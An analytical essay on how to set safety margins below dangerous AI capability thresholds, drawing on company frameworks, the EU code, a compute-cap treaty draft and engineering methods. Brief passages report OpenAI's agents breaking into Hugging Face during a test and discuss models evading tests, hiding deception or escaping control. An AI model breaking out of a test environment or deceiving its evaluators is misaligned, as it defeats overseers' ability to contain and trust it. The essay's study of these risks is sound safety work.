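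OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that tests over the previous few days had shown significant advances in the hacking ability of Astra, a forthcoming model. The company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Until then, OpenAI had never placed a model at that level.

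Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The company had also suspended many experiments until it could move them to more secure computers. Some of these measures were a response to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

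OpenAI acted when it could not rule the danger out, 25 days before it reached a firm conclusion, which gave it time to put stricter monitoring and security in place. It estimates that the monitoring alone adds roughly 20 percent to the computation used to run the monitored models. But the precaution began only once Astra existed, so this kind of caution comes too late for a policy that has to prevent anyone from building a model above some level.

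OpenAI also did less than the strictest reading of its framework would require. It delayed its largest training run but continued smaller ones, and it describes this as a slowdown, not a general halt. In its defence, the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified safeguards, and OpenAI was writing and introducing them during those weeks. It has said that it will revise the framework.

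### Thresholds that only show up afterwards

The most important company thresholds for proposals to stop short of superintelligence are those for AI that speeds up AI research, since such a system could help build much stronger ones. All three companies have such a threshold, and each defines it at least partly by how much progress has already sped up.

OpenAI's Critical level has two possible triggers. The first is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. The second is that, for several months, a model generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024 (for example, four weeks). OpenAI labels the second trigger a lagging indicator. If "several months" means three, AI would have advanced about three generations, or 15 months at the 2024 pace, by the time the company could confirm it.

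Google DeepMind's equivalent is a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", making progress substantially faster than in the past. An alert threshold could give some warning of this, but it would have to rely on a forecast. Anthropic's threshold explicitly includes forecasts. It is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate and AI research done by AI is plausibly a major cause. It is also met if AI models could replace all of the company's researchers at no more than five times the cost.

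Anthropic has revised this definition twice in 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". One difficulty is that AI may be doing a lot of research while overall progress stays constant because something else is slowing down. Anthropic decided that this case would not meet the definition, because progress might well continue at the same rate. It adds that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with milder safeguards, may be sensible. These would be a kind of buffer, but Anthropic has not set any.

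A buffer set as a fixed ratio lasts for less time when progress speeds up. Anthropic illustrates its threshold with an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts almost ten months. If the rate of progress doubles, effective compute grows 81-fold a year, and the same buffer lasts less than five months.

### A required margin without a number

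The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) goes further than the companies' own policies in one respect, because it makes a safety margin a requirement. Developers sign the code voluntarily, as a way of showing that they comply with the EU AI Act. Measure 4.1 tells them to include a margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, and it names three groups of uncertainty that the margin has to cover:

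- changes in the source of the risk, such as a model that becomes more capable after the assessment
- errors in the assessment itself, such as abilities that the tests failed to bring out
- safeguards that fail, for example because someone gets round them or switches them off

The measure calls only for a margin appropriate to the risk, with no number or method for calculating one. A developer that allowed a factor of 2 for each group would have a total margin of 8 if it multiplied the factors, as toxicologists do, and a smaller one if it argued that the three problems were unlikely to occur together. Either margin would seem to satisfy the text.

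Still, the list is better than a bare instruction to be careful, because it gives a regulator something specific to ask about. One of its examples of assessment error is the historical accuracy of similar assessments. A company could calculate this from its own records by comparing what its tests first found with what the same model later proved able to do. Fishery scientists size their buffers in much the same way. However, developers would have to keep such records for some years, and tests change quickly.

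The third group is less like the margins in earlier sections. A safeguard can fail even if the developer has measured the model's ability perfectly, so no margin on test scores could cover that failure. Safeguard failure belongs with what nuclear analysts call the margin in the process, and it needs a separate allowance.

Google DeepMind's framework lists factors that an assessment of the remaining risk "could take into account", in almost the same words as the code. These include later gains in ability and safeguards that someone circumvents, deactivates or subverts. The framework does not state a margin for them. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate document on how they meet European and Californian rules. OpenAI (2026) presents its document as an application of its existing framework to those rules.

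*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* also calls for a margin below intolerable levels, and comes closer to quantifying it by proposing to set some thresholds halfway to the level of a human expert. This is useful because testers can measure human experts today, while there is no model that has caused a catastrophe for them to test.

But "halfway" depends on where the scale begins. Suppose experts score 60 percent on a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Halfway from zero to 60 is 30 percent, but random guessing gives 25 percent on average, and halfway from 25 to 60 is 42.5 percent. Half the score also needn't mean half the ability. If the hardest questions are the ones that matter for making a weapon, a model at the halfway point may be far from dangerous, or it may already be able to do everything except one step that its user can manage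 without help. The proposal is best seen as a convention, like the toxicologists' factor of 100, and it would need the same kind of testing against cases with known answers.

### A cap below today's frontier

Anthropic made its promises conditional because it could not bind its competitors. A treaty would bind every developer in the countries that joined. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted one that would forbid using more than 10²⁴ operations to train an AI model. MIRI chose such a low figure because nobody knows where the danger begins. Any estimate of how much computation a dangerous system would need could be far too high, so the cap has to leave room for a large error.

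The cap is a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of 10²⁶ FLOP, Kaplan's upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The gap in ability is smaller than it looks because training has become more efficient, and developers could still train fairly capable models under the cap.

An obvious objection is that people have used models trained with more computation than this for years without a catastrophe. Unlike Diekert's reservoir users, developers would have to go back below the level they have reached. Companies have also invested in going further, and would give up new models that they had good reason to expect.

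The best answer to this objection is that a fixed cap would allow more capable models as methods improve. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would match a run of 10²⁶ with today's methods after about 2.6 years. The low cap accounts for that progress in advance. A cap that started at today's frontier and fell sixfold every year would give the same protection. It would be less disruptive at first, but governments would have to agree on a stricter limit each year, using an estimate of progress that could easily be wrong.

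MIRI's draft also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer, and the margin depends heavily on these restrictions. If they cut the yearly gain in efficiency from sixfold to 1.5-fold, the hundredfold gap would last about 11 years instead of 2.6. They are harder to enforce than limits on chips, which inspectors can count in a data centre, because a better training method may be a few pages of mathematics. They would also hold back science, because much of the research that makes models more efficient also makes them cheaper and more useful for harmless purposes.

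A low cap makes chips harder to monitor. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a developer would need about 29,000 of them to carry out 10²⁶ operations in a hundred days, but only about 290 to carry out 10²⁴. To enforce the lower cap, governments would have to track much smaller groups of computers, many of which do ordinary work for universities and businesses. A wide margin reduces the danger from an error in the estimate, but it puts many more people under inspection.

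Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw both superintelligent systems and systems with certain "precursor" traits. In principle, the precursor ban is a buffer, because it would apply before a system reached the level that the bill is mainly meant to prevent. The bill's clause on easily modifiable systems also accounts for some of the abilities that a developer's own tests might miss.

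A trait gives warning only if it reliably appears at least one model generation before superintelligence and a test can detect it. If a single training run can produce both the trait and superintelligence, the developer will discover them together. A trait that appears very early gives more warning, but banning it also outlaws many systems that would never have become dangerous. A list of traits doesn't show whether the buffer is large enough, because it doesn't give the distance between each trait and superintelligence, and nobody has yet observed the order in which they arrive.

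## The three methods applied to an AI capability limit

Suppose a treaty forbids any AI system with a 50% time horizon of 1,000 hours or more. Such a system would succeed at half of the software tasks that take a human expert about six months of full-time work. This invented limit is about 37 times the longest time horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured in public models in November 2026, which was 27 hours. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, public models will reach the limit about 19 months after those measurements. The drafters need to decide at what measured time horizon developers must stop.

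The drafters first have to decide what counts as a 1,000-hour task. METR counts a task as long only if people can't easily split it up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't qualify. Cotra suspects that few tasks are very long in this sense, because several people can usually share a project that would take one person months. In the extreme case, a team of AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it. But if it did, the danger the drafters expect at 1,000 hours would begin at about 80 hours.

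### The structural method: a spread for the failure point

A structural engineer would treat the time horizon at which harm begins as the strength of a beam, and the model's true time horizon as the load. Nobody knows either exactly, so the safety factor has to cover the spread of both. Errors in time horizons are ratios, so the calculation uses logarithms:

safety factor = e^(z × √(s² + m²))

Here s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the failure point, and m is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the measurement. The drafters choose z based on what chance of crossing the failure point they will accept. z is 1.645 for a 5 percent chance, 2.33 for 1 percent and 3.8 for 0.007 percent, which is the European target for ordinary buildings.

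Researchers have some data on m. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95 percent interval was 2.3 times the estimate, which gives an m of about 0.42. Engineers measure s by breaking beams, but nobody has data on it for AI, because no system with a known time horizon has yet failed in the way the treaty is meant to prevent. The table shows the highest time horizon the treaty could permit under three guesses for s, all with 1,000 hours as the middle estimate.

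| Assumed: the failure point is 95% likely to be within | 5% chance accepted | 1% chance accepted | 0.007% chance accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| a factor of 2 of 1,000 hours | 403 hours | 276 hours | 122 hours |
| a factor of 10 | 128 hours | 55 hours | 9 hours |
| a factor of 100 | 20 hours | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The limit ranges from 7 minutes to 403 hours across the nine cases, and today's best public models would be legal in five of them. Better tests would hardly narrow the range, because the larger spread accounts for most of the sum. In the middle row, a perfect measurement would raise the first figure only from 128 to 145 hours.

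The drafters also have to choose a column of the table. According to Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk in nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, and developers have to show that they meet it. US aviation, for example, allows a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites that figure and recommends that AI companies define acceptable levels of risk too. But it recommends using these levels mainly to help set capability thresholds, and never as the sole basis for a decision, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. This applies to the estimates in the last column of the table, which depend on the far tail of a curve for which there are no data.

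None of these figures accounts for the increase from one model to the next. The largest recent increase was about 2.4-fold, so under a permitted level of 128 hours, a developer would have to stop training successors once a model reached about 53 hours.

### The criticality method: a system known to be at the limit

Nuclear analysts check their computer codes against laboratory assemblies whose k-effective is known to be 1. The equivalent for AI would be a set of systems known to have a time horizon of exactly 1,000 hours. No such system exists, and building one would break the treaty. A physicist can also add water to an assembly gradually and drain it afterwards, whereas a developer can't be sure of getting back every copy of a trained model.

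Evaluators could at least prepare the tasks. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 person-years. Even if all the specialists worked at the same time, the timing would take about six months, and AI time horizons would roughly triple in that period.

For now, any claim about 1,000-hour tasks has to be extrapolated from tasks of about 30 hours or less. The NRC's guidance discourages nuclear analysts from extrapolating by more than 10 percent, and here the gap is more than thirtyfold. Extrapolating has some support, because Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, except in the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. If that trend continues, a tenfold buffer at the top of the scale is real. But *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores may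 show only which of two models is better, not how many times better. In that case a safety factor, which is a ratio, has no clear meaning.

Suppose that the drafters extrapolate anyway. They have a measured uncertainty of 2.3 and need a residual allowance for errors that nobody has found. The NRC bases its smallest allowance partly on past errors, and METR's own curve-fitting error had raised time horizons by up to a factor of 1.25. Using that figure as the allowance gives:

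1,000 / (2.3 × 1.25) = 348 hours

The drafters could instead assume that the residual allowance, which covers undiscovered errors, takes up the same share of the margin as in the earlier nuclear example, a little over three-quarters on a logarithmic scale. This change alone raises the total margin to 37-fold and lowers the permitted level from 348 hours to 27, which public models have already reached.

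Developers might ask for a higher limit because tests seem to overstate what models can do in practice. Naam found a 33-fold gap between benchmarks and OpenAI's internal work, and full credit for that gap would raise the limit to 33,000 hours. The NRC generally refuses credit for favourable errors that nobody fully understands, and its reasoning applies well here. Naam also found that the gap is growing, so a correction based on today's models might be wrong for the next ones.

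Even with good data, this method would cover only the distance between a model's time horizon and the treaty limit. A k-effective of 1 is the failure point by definition, but the drafters chose the limit of 1,000 hours, and checking the tests, however thorough, would not show whether they chose the right number.

### The toxicological method: a stand-in and a factor for each gap

Toxicologists can test harmful doses on rats instead of people. In place of a dangerous AI system, researchers might similarly test a model that is very good at one thing, such as hacking, and weak at everything else. They would let it attack copies of real systems on an isolated network and record the level of skill at which serious damage begins. The network would need stronger isolation than the test from which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

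If such a stand-in did no serious harm up to a time horizon of 1,000 hours, that horizon would be the equivalent of a NOAEL. The drafters would divide it by a factor for each gap between the stand-in and a real system. All the factors in the table are guesses, though evidence supports some of them.

| Gap | Evidence | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stand-in differs from a frontier model | None | 2 | 10 |
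| The test did not bring out the model's full ability | Two test set-ups gave results up to about 50 percent apart | 1.5 | 5 |
| People improve the model after the test | OpenAI's o1 gained about a year's progress over GPT-4o with nearly the same pretraining loss | 2 | 10 |
| The dangerous skill is ahead of programming skill | METR expects time horizons in different fields to range over several orders of magnitude | 1 | 100 |

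Multiplying the low guesses gives a total factor of 6 and a limit of 167 hours. Multiplying the high guesses gives a factor of 50,000 and a limit of just over a minute. Multiplying the high guesses together exaggerates the factor needed, an objection some toxicologists have raised about their own factors. If each low guess is the median and each high guess the 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution, and the four gaps are independent, a total factor of about 1,170 is enough 95 percent of the time. That factor gives a limit of 51 minutes.

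Most of this comes from the last row. If evaluators measured the dangerous skill itself instead of inferring it from programming tasks, they could drop that row's factor. The total would fall to 79 and the limit would rise to nearly 13 hours. That is still below what today's best models can do, but no other single change to the table would raise the limit as much.

### Replacing the guesses with data

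Defenders of these methods can reply that toxicologists also began with guesses and tested them later. Some of the missing inputs could come from existing systems.

Tests on weaker models could supply the factor for elicitation. One team could test an old public model for two weeks while another spent six months trying to get the best possible performance from it, and the ratio of their results would replace the guess of 1.5 to 5. Repeating this on several generations of models would show whether the ratio is growing. These tests are safe and fairly cheap because people already use the models.

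Researchers could measure a failure point for one kind of harm by testing a narrow ability such as hacking. They could build copies of 50 company networks and record the level of hacking skill at which each one is breached. If 95 percent were breached within a factor of 3 of 1,000 hours, the structural method would give a limit of 314 hours at a 5 percent chance of failure. The spread would be measured, like the one engineers get from breaking beams. However, it would apply only to hacking networks like the copies, and wouldn't show when a system could evade human control or build a much stronger successor.

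Past forecasts have erred in both directions. In March 2026 Cotra replaced the January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon for the end of the year with a guess of over 100 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the January forecast, though it comes from a new set of tasks. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen a reasonable case for time horizons of 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's measured time horizon that month was 2.3 hours.

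These misses are about three- or fourfold, which suggests that an allowance of 2.4 for the next model may be too small. With an allowance of 4, a permitted level of 128 hours would mean stopping at 32 hours. But forecasting errors measure how badly people predict when models will reach a given level, not what happens when they get there, so we can't use them to estimate the missing spread for the failure point.

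### How a margin wears away

A margin may shrink after the drafters have set it. How long it lasts depends on its size and on the rate of growth:

years = ln(margin) / ln(yearly growth)

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold a year. A tenfold buffer then lasts about 12 months. A 1.5-fold buffer lasts about 2 months, which is barely enough for a few rounds of thorough tests.

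This calculation applies if developers keep building stronger models. If they all stop at 100 hours, the buffer below 1,000 shrinks only as better tools and further training improve existing models. A developer who broke the rule would then need 12 months to cross the buffer, so inspectors would have that long to notice.

The same buffer used to last longer. According to ryan_greenblatt, the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. At those rates, a tenfold buffer lasts about 23, 20 and 15 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that the pace would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. It had not slowed by November. A year's warning required a 3.3-fold buffer at the historical rate and requires a tenfold one now. It would require a hundredfold buffer if the doubling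 time halved again.

A limit on training computation differs because its margin shrinks as training methods improve, even if everyone obeys the limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate that efficiency triples each year, so a model that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold per year. Ho and colleagues' main estimate is sixfold. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, they also compared individual models directly and found yearly gains from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but they had little data and consider this method quite unreliable.

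| Yearly gain in efficiency | How long a tenfold margin lasts under a fixed cap |
|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years |
| 6× | 1.3 years |
| 10× | 1 year |
| 400× | 5 months |

The averages may also mislead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from replacing an older type of neural network with the transformer. A margin might last for years and then disappear with one such invention. The paper also found that gains depend on scale. The usual estimate is 22,000-fold over ten years, but for very small training runs of 10¹⁶ operations the gain could be only 20-fold, and a tenfold margin would then last almost eight years. This is some support for a low cap, but 10¹⁶ operations is a hundred million times less than MIRI's proposed cap, and the gain at that cap may be quite different.

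If nothing limits computation, developers add chips as well as improve their methods. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute from pretraining grows more than tenfold a year, and that improvements made after pretraining bring the total to more than thirtyfold. At thirtyfold growth a year, a tenfold margin in effective compute lasts about eight months.

A limit on pretraining loss would fall in between, since loss reflects better pretraining methods but not gains from reinforcement learning. In Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, each company would stay at such a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. The margin would have to last until then, and nobody knows how long that will be.

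All these rates could increase if AI does more of the research. METR investigated Anthropic in October 2026. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with an interval of 1.3 to 3, and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half after allowing for the extra computation that Anthropic probably gave its researchers.

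If Tadepalli's model is right, drafters could make a margin last longer by limiting the computation used for research. In the model, the pace of progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computation to the power 0.45. Cutting that computation to a quarter would slow progress to 54 percent of its former pace, so a tenfold margin that would have lasted 2.1 years would last 3.9.

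### A k-effective for AI research

Theory also gives a threshold of 1 for whether automated AI research would accelerate itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems expand the research workforce, which then builds better systems. In a simple version, progress speeds up without more chips if each doubling of research effort more than doubles what AI researchers can do, and it fades if the gain is smaller. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) expresses the parts of this condition as ratios of observable growth rates to the growth of research inputs, which makes them measurable in principle. Companies can also record how much research AI does and how they allocate their computation, two of the quantities in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier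 labs*. But the growth rates are uncertain, as the range from twofold to 400-fold illustrates, and the ratio may change as AI takes over more tasks. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that the loop is stronger than it had seemed but that a shortage of computation for experiments could still hold it back: "Still could go either way." Nuclear analysts can check their calculations against hundreds of assemblies known to be at 1, but nobody has observed an AI research programme at that point.

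### The dispute over borrowing from engineering

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote in 2021 that AI developers would succeed if they adopted the safety practices common in other professional engineering fields. He called the wholesale rejection of these practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that a group of very smart people had made. In 2022 he argued for a detailed specification, perhaps hundreds of pages long, of what AI systems should do in each area of use and how much error is acceptable. Companies now write long documents like this for their chatbots.

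Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm, replies in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that the engineers he worked with knew exactly what a part had to do and under what conditions. They used models to predict its performance from the tolerances of its components and to work out how much margin it needed. They ran tests mainly to check the predictions, which could expose problems nobody had thought of. Byrnes thinks nobody could write such a specification for an AI system that founds and runs a company, because much of its value would come from doing things nobody has yet imagined.

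Byrnes still considers the practices the bare minimum, because an AI system that could take power irreversibly has to work the first time, like a sensor on a probe to the sun. Byrnes admits to not knowing how to apply them, and criticises OpenAI and its competitors for racing ahead without them. Achiam and Byrnes disagree mainly about whether the methods are ready to use.

A capability limit avoids part of Byrnes's objection, because it specifies only what a system must not be able to do. One commenter on the post draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson's methods for preventing industrial accidents, and similarly suggests specifying the unwanted outcomes and the conditions that make them possible. But the drafters would still have to know which time horizon makes the outcome possible, and that requires the understanding Byrnes says is missing.

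Byrnes also doubts that testing in steps would help. If a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, it is no use testing one with a tenth of the yield, then two-tenths, and so on. This is right if the smaller bombs give no warning, and the same applies to small steps towards any unknown limit. AI models might give more warning than bombs, for instance by trying to escape from tests while still too weak to succeed. But a developer would need a reason to expect such signs before relying on them.

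The Manhattan Project's scientists calculated the risk of igniting the atmosphere. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), the personal view of a former ExxonMobil engineer, recounts that the physicist Arthur Compton decided beforehand to leave the project if that risk was above 3 in a million. The engineer points out that the scientists understood the physics well enough to do the calculation. Safety engineers in industry usually have years of failure records and detailed causal models, while frontier AI labs "have benchmarks."

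The engineer also worries that AI failures are becoming harder to see. A flat tyre is an evident failure, and a flat spare is a hidden one that the driver may discover only in an emergency. Training a model to pass tests for deception may teach it to deceive without being caught, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one. Records of past failures would then be incomplete even if companies kept them carefully. The engineer argues against building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely, since mature industries don't begin operations whose safety they can't guarantee.

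Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, draw on experience with critical systems such as aircraft flight control. They accept that the traditional methods are hard to apply to AI but think developers should try. In their view, red-teaming and similar external tests give very low confidence, and doing more of them isn't enough, because critical systems require different methods from everyday ones. When engineers can't understand a component, they can add a guard, which is a simpler and more reliable component that checks what the first one does. A nuclear plant's protection system, for example, needs only a few measurements, such as pressure and temperature, and no detailed picture of the core. A guard on an AI system might limit which computers the system can reach. That would help contain a model after training, but it wouldn't help a developer decide whether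 to train the model.

Bloomfield and Rushby also report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check that the system met its safety requirements. The accidents came from requirements that were wrong or incomplete, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. A treaty that set its limit at 1,000 hours when the danger began at 80 would have the same kind of fault. More accurate tests would not correct it, because a dangerous model could still pass them all.
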